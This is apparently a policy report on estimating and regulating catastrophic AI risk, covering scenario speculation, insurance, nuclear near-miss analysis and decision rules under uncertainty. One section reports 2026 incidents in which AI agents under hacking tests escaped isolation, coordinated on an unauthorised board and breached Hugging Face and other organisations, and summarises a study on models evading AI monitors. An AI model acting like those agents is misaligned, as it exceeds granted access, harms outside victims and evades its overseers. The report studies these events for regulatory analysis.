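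A good scenario has a turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the loss. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist gets help from an AI system with a chemical attack on a subway. If somebody had been monitoring requests to the system, the authorities could have checked laboratories and warned the transit operator. Identifying turning points helps a cost-benefit analyst see where a rule could apply and estimate the share of harm it would prevent.

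Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that have happened. Each round of the method moves one disaster from the first group to the second. The analyst then adds up the expected yearly losses from the different kinds of disaster. The total leaves out unimagined disasters, because nobody can estimate them, and the slow, everyday costs of AI, which the team chose not to cover.

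Suppose that the only observed kind of disaster costs $1 billion a year on average and that underwriters have priced three imagined ones.

| Imagined disaster | Frequency | Cost | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blackout | One in 100 years | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Collapse of a payment system | One in 500 years | $200 billion | $400 million |
| Loss of control that kills a million people | One in 10,000 years | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

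The process gives a total of $2.5 billion a year. An analyst who uses only the historical record gets $1 billion. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but happens to notice a fifth of the imagined risk gets $1.3 billion, which is $1.2 billion less than the process gives.

The paper gives a general formula for that gap and shows that an analyst who doesn't speculate also understates how widely losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds and less once other people start imagining the same disasters. The paper also proves that there is a best point to stop, when writing and pricing the next story would cost more than the story is worth.

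These proofs show less than they seem to, because they measure the error of the analyst who did no organised speculation against the process's estimate rather than against the true risk. If the underwriters' frequency for loss of control is ten times too high, the true total is $1.6 billion. The process's estimate is then $900 million too high, while the analyst's is only $300 million too low.

The team allows for errors in the estimated costs but assumes that they average out to zero. That is a large assumption about events nobody has seen, and the team concedes that underwriters have no "reality check". The experts' forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices erred mostly in one direction, so such errors need not cancel.

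Detailed scenarios make a loss easier to estimate, since an insurer can look up what it covers near a particular street corner. But the probability of a bomb on that corner on that morning is practically zero, so the underwriter has to estimate how often any attack of that general kind would happen, which depends on how broadly she defines that kind. Carpenter and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask which details matter for estimating frequency, but they leave the question open.

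Professional disaster-writing could produce panic, with a frightening story pushing the loss estimate past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. To prevent this, the paper proposes keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can give a lurid story a very low frequency. This works if underwriters grow more sceptical as stories grow more extreme, which the model assumes. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the paper shows that speculation can make the estimate worse, especially in the early rounds.

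The paper lists other weaknesses. Its model treats disasters as independent, though a newly discovered software flaw may set off a string of attacks, and a failed power grid can bring down banks and transport. Malicious people could learn from published stories, and an AI system trying to evade its overseers might avoid the actions described in them and choose others. The team therefore suggests keeping some stories private, though this would mean sharing less.

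### A data call for AI

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) turned the idea into a practical proposal for a government data call on catastrophic AI risk. The terrorism programme has run 11 data calls. Answering has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent of the relevant firms respond. By contrast, 57 firms took part in the disaster exercises that Lloyd's of London ran in 2023.

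The 2026 terrorism scenario already involves infrastructure that AI relies on. Terrorists crash a cargo plane into a group of data centres in Virginia while others use malware to disable a large cloud provider, which restores service within a week. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, disability claims and economic losses.

Carpenter and his co-authors expect critics to say that AI disasters could be too large and too interconnected for this treatment. They reply that much of the loss would take familiar forms, such as blackouts, which cost the same whatever caused them. They also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, but insurers across the United States now cover it. This comparison leaves out that the terrorism insurance market recovered with the help of a federal promise to pay most of the largest losses. A data call alone would provide information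 but no such promise.

The size objection is stronger for loss of control. Insurers can price the loss of a building because they have paid claims on many buildings. The million-death event used in the earlier calculations would cost $10 trillion, a hundred times the most the terrorism programme would cover in a year, and an insurer asked to price it would be guessing much like anybody else.

The proposal is cheap, however. Carpenter and his co-authors put federal spending on the terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year, about 2 percent of the example rule's cost. Insurers' time would add another $7 million if 700 firms each spent 100 hours on the answers at $100 an hour. But a data call prevents harm only if a regulator or a developer changes something because of the answers.

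### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also began with imagined disasters. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published estimates for accidents at a large reactor about 30 miles from a city. The mildest would have killed nobody, while the worst would have killed 3,400 people and caused $7 billion of property damage. In 1975 the Rasmussen Report added an estimate of how likely a meltdown was. Its engineers broke an accident into a chain of equipment failures and human mistakes, estimated the chance of each, and multiplied. The U.S. Treasury notes that they found accidents more likely than people had believed, but with much smaller effects on the public.

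Real events soon tested such calculations. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation but closed off the leak in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and the core partly melted. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its accident sequence precursor programme to look systematically for warnings like the one at Davis-Besse.

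The programme's analysts start with a reported event and ask what else would have had to fail for the reactor core to be damaged. They take the actual failures as given and assign everything that worked its usual probability of failing. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair, but the other starts and the core is not damaged. If that generator fails 2 percent of the time, and the operators would fail to restore power in time in 5 percent of those cases, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000.

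The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the added probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 inspectors found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant and left only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, and the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

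Analysts can also estimate how often cores will be damaged by adding up the probabilities for all events and dividing by the total years that reactors have run. In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did this for 1969 to 1979 and got roughly one accident per 220 to 600 years of reactor operation, compared with the Rasmussen Report's central estimate of one in 20,000. Industry reviewers thought the Oak Ridge figure was far too high, but because it was based on near misses, the two sides could argue about specific events.

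The method depends on several things that the nuclear industry has. The law requires operators to report faults. Engineers have drawings of each plant and failure records for its pumps, valves and generators. Everybody agrees on which outcome to avoid and on the main ways it could happen.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its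 own agents had probably caused it.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

No company seems to have published what any of these incidents cost. The incidents look like deviations, the mildest of Stix and colleagues' three grades. An analyst estimating their cost would count the victims' investigations and repairs as well as the developers' response. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, which may well have cost more than the break-in.

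To treat the Hugging Face breach as a near miss, the analyst first has to choose the serious harm it might have led to. One candidate is a wider attack through the software that Hugging Face distributes, which would resemble NotPetya and whose cost can be roughly estimated. For another of the year's incidents, involving Australia's Medicare portal, the natural candidates are a leak of health records or a halt in payments. A catastrophic loss of control would take a much longer chain of events than any of these harms.

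Suppose four more things would have had to go wrong. The agents would have had to stay undetected for months, obtain computers outside OpenAI's reach, resist attempts to remove them, and do something that killed a million people. The table shows the result of multiplying the probabilities of these four steps, with each step given the same probability.

| Chance of each further failure | Chance of all four | Expected loss per incident |
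|---|---|---|
| 3% | One in 1.2 million | $8 million |
| 10% | One in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 30% | One in 123 | $81 billion |

With one such incident a year, the example rule could never cover its cost in the first row, and would have to remove 30 percent of the risk to do so in the second and 0.4 percent in the third. All three percentages are invented, and no one has failure records that would help choose between them. The four failures also aren't independent, since agents that can hide for months would probably be better at causing the other three.

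### Whether the incidents are evidence about catastrophe

Some of what a catastrophic loss of control would require has now happened. Agents escaped an environment meant to contain them and cooperated without permission, and their developer did not notice at once. Before July, somebody could have argued that a competent company would not let this happen. Anthropic had similar failures at about the same time, so bad luck at one firm is a poor explanation.

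On the other hand, the agents were taking hacking tests, which rewarded breaking into systems. Anthropic blamed its first three breaches on faulty test settings, which are easier to correct than a model's aims. People regained control in every case. The breaches show that the safeguards are unreliable, but they are weak evidence about the chance of a much more serious incident.

The incidents are good evidence that containment of test systems fails, perhaps often enough for an analyst to estimate a frequency. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would try to keep control from people or succeed in doing so. Most of the uncertainty in the calculation above lies in those later steps, so a regulator could learn a great deal from the incidents and still not know whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a hundred.

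Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to modelling the link in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used 29 sets of tests to score 13 AI models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. They also put the models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful task and an AI monitor missed it.

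Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. The 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95, because there were only 13 models. When the researchers compared models scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. They also built each scenario around traits that went into the score, so some correlation was likely from the start.

Huang and colleagues can rank AI models by how often they misbehave in a simulation, but the score is not a probability and doesn't connect a real incident to a real catastrophe. No accepted risk model makes that connection, so an agency that estimated the probability of a catastrophe given the Hugging Face breach would have to defend every step between the two on its own.

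### What insurers will cover

Insurers already price some AI losses. For years, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays when an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the amount. The full $300 million would be only 3 percent of the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

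Others are limiting what they will pay. The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Catastrophes are harder still to insure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He would like a specialised insurer to cover them, ideally one owned jointly by the main AI developers, but he doubts that one will appear unless the government makes such cover compulsory. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although the company didn't pay for the research.

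*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more hopeful about insuring ordinary losses. It argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and pricing. It separately discusses loss of control, biological attacks and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

Nuclear power is a precedent for shared insurance. Many insurers and lawmakers thought the risk uninsurable until Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. Each site now has $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident operators would owe up to $165.9 million for each of the 94 reactors, bringing the total to about $16.1 billion. Ten AI developers on the same terms could raise about $2.2 billion, roughly a fifth of the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack.

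The terrorism programme would help little, because it pays only for acts that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, which an accidental loss of control is not. It is poorly suited even to cyber-attacks. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a cyber insurance market with over $14 billion in premiums that still has gaps in cover and unstable prices. FDD wants Congress to create a separate federal programme for cyber losses.

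If insurers sold cover for an AI catastrophe, analysts could use the price to estimate how likely insurers thought it was. A policy that paid $1 billion for a premium of $10 million a year would suggest that the insurer put the yearly chance below 1 percent, since the premium must also cover its expenses and profit. An exclusion is much less informative, because insurers also refuse unlikely risks when the losses would be too large or would hit all their customers at once.

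Policy exclusions would also distort an AI data call. In the terrorism exercise, insurers count only what their existing policies would pay. If those policies excluded AI, insurers could truthfully report a loss close to zero for a disaster that cost the country billions. The Treasury would therefore have to ask them to estimate the whole loss, including the uninsured part.

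## Choosing a decision rule when no estimate can be defended

After using surveys, scenarios and near misses, an agency may still be unable to defend to a reviewer any probability it assigns to a catastrophic loss of control. Expected value, which multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results, then gives no usable answer. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules that need less information, but each works in some conditions and leads to foolish choices in others.

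### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where people know the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. This kind of uncertainty is now usually called Knightian uncertainty. Keynes's examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

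Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, treats AI as a possible case of such uncertainty. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for choosing. Surveys don't solve this, because almost anyone will give a pollster a number, even without a basis for it. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

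Many economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty. This is a fair objection, but an agency's choices still have implications. If the example rule would cut the yearly risk of a million deaths by a tenth, an agency that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if that risk were below 30 in 100,000, whether or not it states a number.

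Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. More often, officials know that a risk lies between, say, 1 and 5 percent, but not where in that range. Break-even analysis often settles such cases. In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so it passes even at the lowest estimate. This report's example rule is harder to judge because it might raise the risk of loss of control, so its benefits could be negative.

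One old shortcut is to treat every outcome as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If she lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is a half. If she splits "no catastrophe" into "minor harm" and "no harm", it falls to a third.

### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Expected value can fail even when an analyst has probabilities. The table starts from a one in 100 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. It shows how much each larger loss adds to the average yearly loss, under two assumptions about how quickly the probability falls as losses grow.

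| Size of loss | Added if each tenfold larger loss is 20 times rarer | Added if it is only 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $25 million | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | $12.5 million | $800 million |
| Total if the rows never end | $200 million | No limit |

In the last column, the tail is so fat that the average never converges. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result, the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The theorem concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a distant and possibly ruined future.

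The proof combines the value of an extra dollar of consumption, which rises as people become poorer, with the probability that they become that poor. Weitzman first sets the value of the extra dollar at C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone reduced to a tenth of today's consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much. If consumption growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the probability of very low consumption falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises, so the average value is finite.

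But nobody knows the spread, so analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Accounting for this uncertainty replaces the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has a fatter tail. As outcomes get worse, the value of the extra dollar then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so its average value is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes the average finite.

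Weitzman illustrated the danger with 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He estimated from these, with an allowance for further gases that warming would release, that the chance of eventual warming above 10°C was about 5 percent and above 20°C about 1 percent. He called the numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and argued that vagueness about extreme outcomes is a reason to take them more seriously, because a less certain probability of disaster makes the prospect worse for someone averse to risk.

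William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a discussion draft, that the theorem needs two special conditions. The harm to wellbeing must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must fall too slowly to offset that growth. In his simplified version, that probability is proportional to consumption raised to the power k, so a low k means a fat tail. Expected wellbeing is then finite only if risk aversion is less than k + 2. It is finite with risk aversion of 2.5 and k of 1.5, but not with risk aversion of 3.5 and k of 1, so a fat tail alone does not produce the result.

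Nordhaus thinks the theorem's condition on wellbeing is unrealistic because it treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under that condition, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, even if the chance were one in 10 followed by a million zeros. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but finitely bad, much as agencies put a finite value on preventing a death. He also found that the distribution of past collapses in national consumption does not seem to have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply.

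He also objects that the theorem does not include a policy. If the worst asteroids cannot be stopped, they make the expected loss enormous but do not affect what we should do. Likewise, a disaster that outside testing could not prevent adds nothing to the benefit of the example rule.

Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). Their positions were closer than the dispute suggests. Weitzman had himself made the average finite by capping the loss at something like a value of statistical life for civilisation, and he warned that the answer would depend heavily on the cap.

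That warning matters for an AI impact assessment even when the theorem does not apply. An agency that caps the loss to answer Pascal's mugging also keeps the average finite, which rules out the theorem. But the two caps given earlier for human extinction, $550 trillion and $82 quadrillion, differ by a factor of about 150. If extinction dominates the average, the result depends mostly on which cap the agency chooses.

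### The precautionary principle

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may do anything that might endanger health or safety until they prove it safe. Sunstein's best-known objection, from his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, is that this rule forbids every option, including inaction and regulation. The table applies this objection to AI, assuming, as before, that powerful AI would prevent a tenth of American deaths.

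| Option | Possible harm | Possible deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Loss of control | 1 million |
| One-year pause | Treatments arrive a year late | 300,000 |
| Example rule | Treatments arrive a week late | About 5,800 |

Nobody can prove that any of the three is harmless, so the strong form rules out all of them. Leaving things as they are is not safe, because people already die of diseases that AI might help cure. This weakens a supporter's possible reply that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to change things.

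Weaker forms of the precautionary principle avoid this problem. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the EU's version, regulators weigh the costs of acting against the costs of not acting. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models invokes the principle.

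The weak form of the precautionary principle gives an agency little guidance. It rebuts the argument that the agency should wait for proof, and it implies that a benefit without a price shouldn't be counted as zero. But it doesn't indicate how much to spend, because that depends on whether a measure is cost-effective, and judging cost-effectiveness requires the estimate the agency doesn't have.

An intermediate version applies precaution only to catastrophes. Its supporters argue that a small chance of an infinite loss, such as the end of all life, outweighs any finite gain. The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it favours restricting AI. They argue that developers in authoritarian states would probably keep developing it, and that capable AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the gains could be infinite too. They prefer to rely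 on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

The fact that earlier inventions did not destroy civilisation is weak support for expecting the same of AI. Keynes listed ways people pretend to know an unknowable future, and the first was to assume that the present is a good guide to it. Sunstein gives almost the same example, in which people expect AI to cause no horrific harm because earlier inventions did not. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to read it if an earlier invention had destroyed civilisation.

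### Maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities, under which the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein reconstructs, illustrates it with a choice between two offers. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A decision-maker following maximin takes the second.

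The rule gives odd results when applied strictly to AI. The table shows one year's effects in billions of dollars, assuming that a catastrophe would kill a million people and that a ban on advanced AI would forfeit all of the lower projected gain from AI, $2 trillion a year.

| Option | If AI proves safe | Worst outcome if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −10,000 |
| Example rule | −0.3 | −10,000.3 |
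| Ban on advanced AI | −2,000 | −2,000 |

Maximin chooses the ban and ranks the example rule last, behind doing nothing. Outside testing can make a catastrophe less likely but can't exclude it, so the worst case under the rule is the catastrophe plus the rule's cost. Maximin favors the rule only if the analyst assumes that the rule can't fail. Maximin also stops favoring the ban after five years, when the ban's lost gains equal the cost of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would instead kill every American, a loss valued at $3.4 quadrillion, maximin would keep the ban in force for 1,700 years.

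The more careful defenders of maximin limit it to special circumstances. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a dated example, which is a reason for caution in applying the argument to new threats.

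The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A society that could remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for a dollar clearly should, but when removal is expensive, the chooser cares about what it gives up. The example rule is close to Rawls's case because it costs each American about 90 cents a year, but a ban on advanced AI is not close to it.

Economists such as Richard Musgrave objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases without them. His own objection is that if a society faces ten or a thousand hazards with catastrophic worst outcomes and unknown probabilities, spending what maximin requires on them may leave nothing for hazards that are merely very bad but 90 percent likely.

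He therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose allowing a technology would at best bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million. Officials following maximin would ban it, but few people would mind risking $10 million for that gain. Experiments on fairness give his approach some indirect support. When researchers asked people to choose how a group should share income, most wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

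Duke and Sunstein (2022), in *Freerolls and binds*, take a related idea from poker, the freeroll, which is a bet that a player can win but can't lose. Few regulations qualify. A rule that required only incident reporting would come fairly close, because it would cost the $30 million a year assumed earlier but wouldn't delay any model or block any product.

### The value of waiting

None of these rules accounts for real option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The 2003 Circular A-4 does, telling agencies to consider deferring a decision when data are lacking, but it adds that delay also has costs.

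Suppose an AI rule would be worth $4 billion over its life if the danger is serious and lose $3 billion if it is slight, and that waiting a year would reveal which is true. If the danger is serious, the year without the rule costs $400 million. The average in the table treats the two cases as equally likely.

| Choice | Danger serious, $ billion | Danger slight, $ billion | Average, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
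| Adopt a permanent rule now | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Wait a year, adopt only if serious | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Adopt now, repeal after a year if slight | 4.0 | −0.3 | 1.85 |

Waiting is worth $1.3 billion more than a permanent rule. Rough probabilities are enough here, which matters because the main objection to the method is that it needs probabilities nobody has. Waiting beats the permanent rule unless the chance of serious danger is above about 88 percent, so two officials who put it at 30 and 70 percent would both choose to wait. If the agency can repeal the rule cheaply, adopting it now is better whenever the chance is above about 43 percent, so the two officials would disagree.

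The calculation changes again if the harm can't be reversed. If the permanent rule had even a 13 in 100,000 chance of averting a million deaths in the year of waiting, that alone would be worth the $1.3 billion.

Opponents of early AI laws have also used the option argument. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold an option to act now or wait until they see where problems arise, and that a premature law gives up that flexibility. He notes that AI would still be governed in the meantime, since federal bodies already have more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. He concedes that the regulator's freedom to act later creates uncertainty for companies, which often want clear rules.

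The argument is sound for harms that courts and recalls can remedy, but incomplete for loss of control, because an option is valuable only if its holder can still use it after learning the answer. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detection depends on someone being required to report, and a reporting requirement is itself an early AI law.

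Winter and Bullock instead conclude from the same idea that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build the capacity to regulate later, by recruiting experts, securing channels for information and writing flexible legal powers. Building that capacity takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger before it starts may be too late for a measured response. They also warn that regulation is hard to change once adopted.

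Their argument that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation is much less convincing. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of a positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. This is the break-even test applied to a very large loss. A useless website warning also passed that test, and so would any plan that claims to build capacity.

### Learning in the laboratory or from use

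Irreversibility also affects how quickly people should adopt AI. In a 2023 model, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society gradually learns whether a technology is dangerous, even without adopting it, and that adoption may be hard to reverse. Under these assumptions, it is better to adopt slowly, because society can learn more about the danger before committing to the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to notice it the more they use it. In his model, a planner chooses the level of adoption in each of two periods. Adoption yields a benefit b, or a larger damage d if AI proves harmful.

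In this example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period is discounted by 5 percent. Without learning, the planner adopts AI fully if the chance of harm is below 25 percent and otherwise not at all. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption under each assumption about learning. In the last column, laboratories have a 90 percent chance of detecting a real harm before the second period.

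| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 68% | None yet |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% | None yet |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None yet |
| 45% | None | None | None | None yet |

At a 28 percent chance of harm, a planner who can learn only from use should adopt AI even though she expects net harm in the first period, because she learns whether to stop or continue. If adoption can be undone, this holds up to a chance of about 39 percent. Gans's printed formula gives a limit of about 64 percent, but it has a minus sign where his derivation gives a plus.

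In the last two columns, adoption that can't be undone makes a hopeful planner more careful. The columns differ in where knowledge comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products that behave the same outside the laboratory, such as medicines. They are worse at showing how people adapt, such as how students change their habits when a chatbot can write their essays.

His model fits the harms he considers, such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyber-attacks, and he treats catastrophic risk as a separate question. Applying the model to a permanent loss of control would be reckless, because its planner always reaches the second period and can act on what she has learned. The larger the potential damage, the lower the probability of harm must be for learning from use to be worthwhile, and for an extinction-sized loss that probability must be close to zero.

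A limited trial lets a regulator learn about a system's harms before deciding on full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than society is and that the regulator can't observe what they expect. In their model, taxes on harm don't produce the best result. The regulator does better by either approving a system at once or requiring a test on a set number of users and using the results to decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the system. More than 50 financial regulators already run such trials, known as sandboxes. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Artificial intelligence*, recommends sandboxes and staged deployment where harms are new and possibly irreversible.

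The model assumes that withdrawing a system ends its effects. That is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers but false for an AI model that people have downloaded. A trial also limits harm only if the test environment is secure, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

### Caution with regular review

In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stephen Gibson and Winston Tang of the Harvard Kennedy School argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI regulation, because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. They compare break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle, and conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution.

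Gibson and Tang combine that caution with the option argument. They treat a regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They think officials should keep monitoring its effects and be willing to reopen the decision. They also want a standard measure of regulatory risk, as in environmental policy, and more rigorous reasoning about effects that no one can price.

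The combination answers some of the objections to each part. Precaution alone gives no reason to relax a rule, and the option argument alone can justify waiting forever. But the combination depends on agencies reopening their decisions. An American agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to go through rulemaking again and defend the repeal in court. The hundreds of repeals planned in 2026 show that a determined administration can do this, though it selected them to cut regulation, not by reviewing each rule on new evidence.

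### Matching the rule to the case

The choice among these methods depends mostly on whether the harm is irreversible, whether regulators would learn anything by waiting, and whether the regulation can be undone. The table applies these tests to four cases.

| Case | Irreversible harm? | Will waiting teach? | Can the rule be undone? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that delete customers' data | No | Yes, from use | Yes | Allow use, count incidents, then price them |
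| Release of a downloadable model that may help make viruses | Yes | Yes, from laboratory trials | Yes | Delay release until the trials report |
| Outside testing against loss of control | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly | Precaution at a limited cost, with a review date |
| Long ban on advanced AI | Yes | Unclear | With difficulty | None of the simple rules |

In the case of the deleted data, the regulator loses little by waiting, and the first year of incidents will provide figures for an ordinary assessment. The case for delay is clearest for the downloadable model because, unlike a delay, its release is permanent. From a laboratory trial with novices, which takes months, the regulator can learn something that she would otherwise learn only from an attack.

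Most of the example rule's cost recurs each year, so Congress or an agency could end the rule and save most of the money. That makes it a better candidate for early adoption than a rule that forces developers to rebuild their systems. Waiting would provide some evidence of how often containment fails, as the incidents of 2026 did, but much less evidence of whether an AI system could keep control permanently. The agency could state in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or drop the rule, such as three years of testing that found nothing the developers had missed.

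A long ban would avoid the worst outcome, as maximin requires, but it fails Rawls's condition about gains, and ending it might not bring back research teams that had moved abroad. Sunstein admits that decision theory can't supply the judgment needed in the hardest cases. He still favors strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and if that means taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That position is easy to accept for a rule that costs 90 cents a person, but for a ban it gives too little weight to his own warning that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and safety.

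## How precautionary rules and pauses have fared

Governments have often restricted products or activities before anyone could prove they were dangerous, and some of those restrictions are now old enough to judge. Four questions about them matter for AI rules: whether they withstood legal and political challenges, whether they reduced the risk, what they cost, and whether officials revised them as evidence came in. The AI laws and pauses are too recent to judge on all of these points.

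### Antibiotics and modified crops in Europe

In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers withdrew permission for four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Doctors were about to start using a closely related drug for infections that resisted other treatments, and ministers feared that resistant bacteria would pass from livestock to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm.

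Pfizer sued, and in 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges held that the EU could act before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent. But they ruled out action on a purely hypothetical risk and required as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. Ministers could depart from their advisers' opinion if they gave scientific reasons. The court also treated cost-benefit analysis as one way to test whether a measure is proportionate, so the precautionary principle in EU law does not excuse officials from doing it.

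An EU measure against loss of control over AI would have to meet the same test. A hypothetical scenario about a future system would probably not be enough by itself. Documented cases of AI systems escaping test environments are closer to the evidence the Council had in 1998, which included counts of resistant bacteria in Danish livestock.

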